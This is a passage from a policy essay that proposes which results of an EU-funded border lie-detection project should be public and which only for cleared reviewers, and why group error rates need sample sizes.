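| Overall share of lies that the system misses | Public at once | Legislators and buyers need to know whether it works |
| Ethics objections and the consortium's responses | Public at once | Readers can see whether anyone raised a problem and what happened next |
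| Share of lies missed in each group | Cleared reviewers | A gang could choose couriers from the group that the system reads worst |
| Facial movements it measures, thresholds and known ways to fool it | Cleared reviewers | A liar could practise |
| Recordings of volunteers | Cleared reviewers, who check a sample until the deletion date | The recordings are personal data, but without them nobody can recount the errors |
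| Source code and trained model | Cleared reviewers | A competitor could copy them, and a smuggler could rehearse against them |
| Method for which a partner seeks a patent | Public when the patent office publishes the application | The partner no longer has a secret to protect |
| Progress reports | Public one year after the project ends, without details that would help someone fool the system | The partners have had time to use their lead over competitors |
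| Repairable security flaws | Public after repair; reviewers set a date for a decision if there is none | An attacker can no longer use a repaired flaw, and the date puts pressure on the developer |

The false alarm rate of a lie detector for older women can be published, so that they know how often it will wrongly accuse them. The rate at which it misses their lies is restricted because smugglers could use it to decide whether to recruit them. Cleared reviewers should still see the restricted rate, since a large difference between groups may mean that the system does not detect lying at all.

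Each rate has to be reported with the number of people tested. If a consortium tests eight honest travellers from one ethnic group and wrongly flags two, the false alarm rate is 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. Without the number, readers might call the system discriminatory or fair without enough evidence for either. If a group is so small that volunteers could be identified, the consortium should test more people before it publishes.

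The companies would probably object most to publishing the false alarm rates and the ethics objections, because these could put off buyers. But most buyers are public authorities, and a border force that would reject the system after seeing this information ought to see it. A company that cannot accept this could decline the grant and fund the product itself.

This division would give the public more than Breyer won in court, where the judges let REA withhold assessments of the project's own technology. The Commission could adopt it without a new access law by writing the terms into future grant agreements before companies decide whether to apply. A consortium that later wanted to move a result out of the public part could ask the cleared reviewers, who would have 30 days to decide and would publish their reason.
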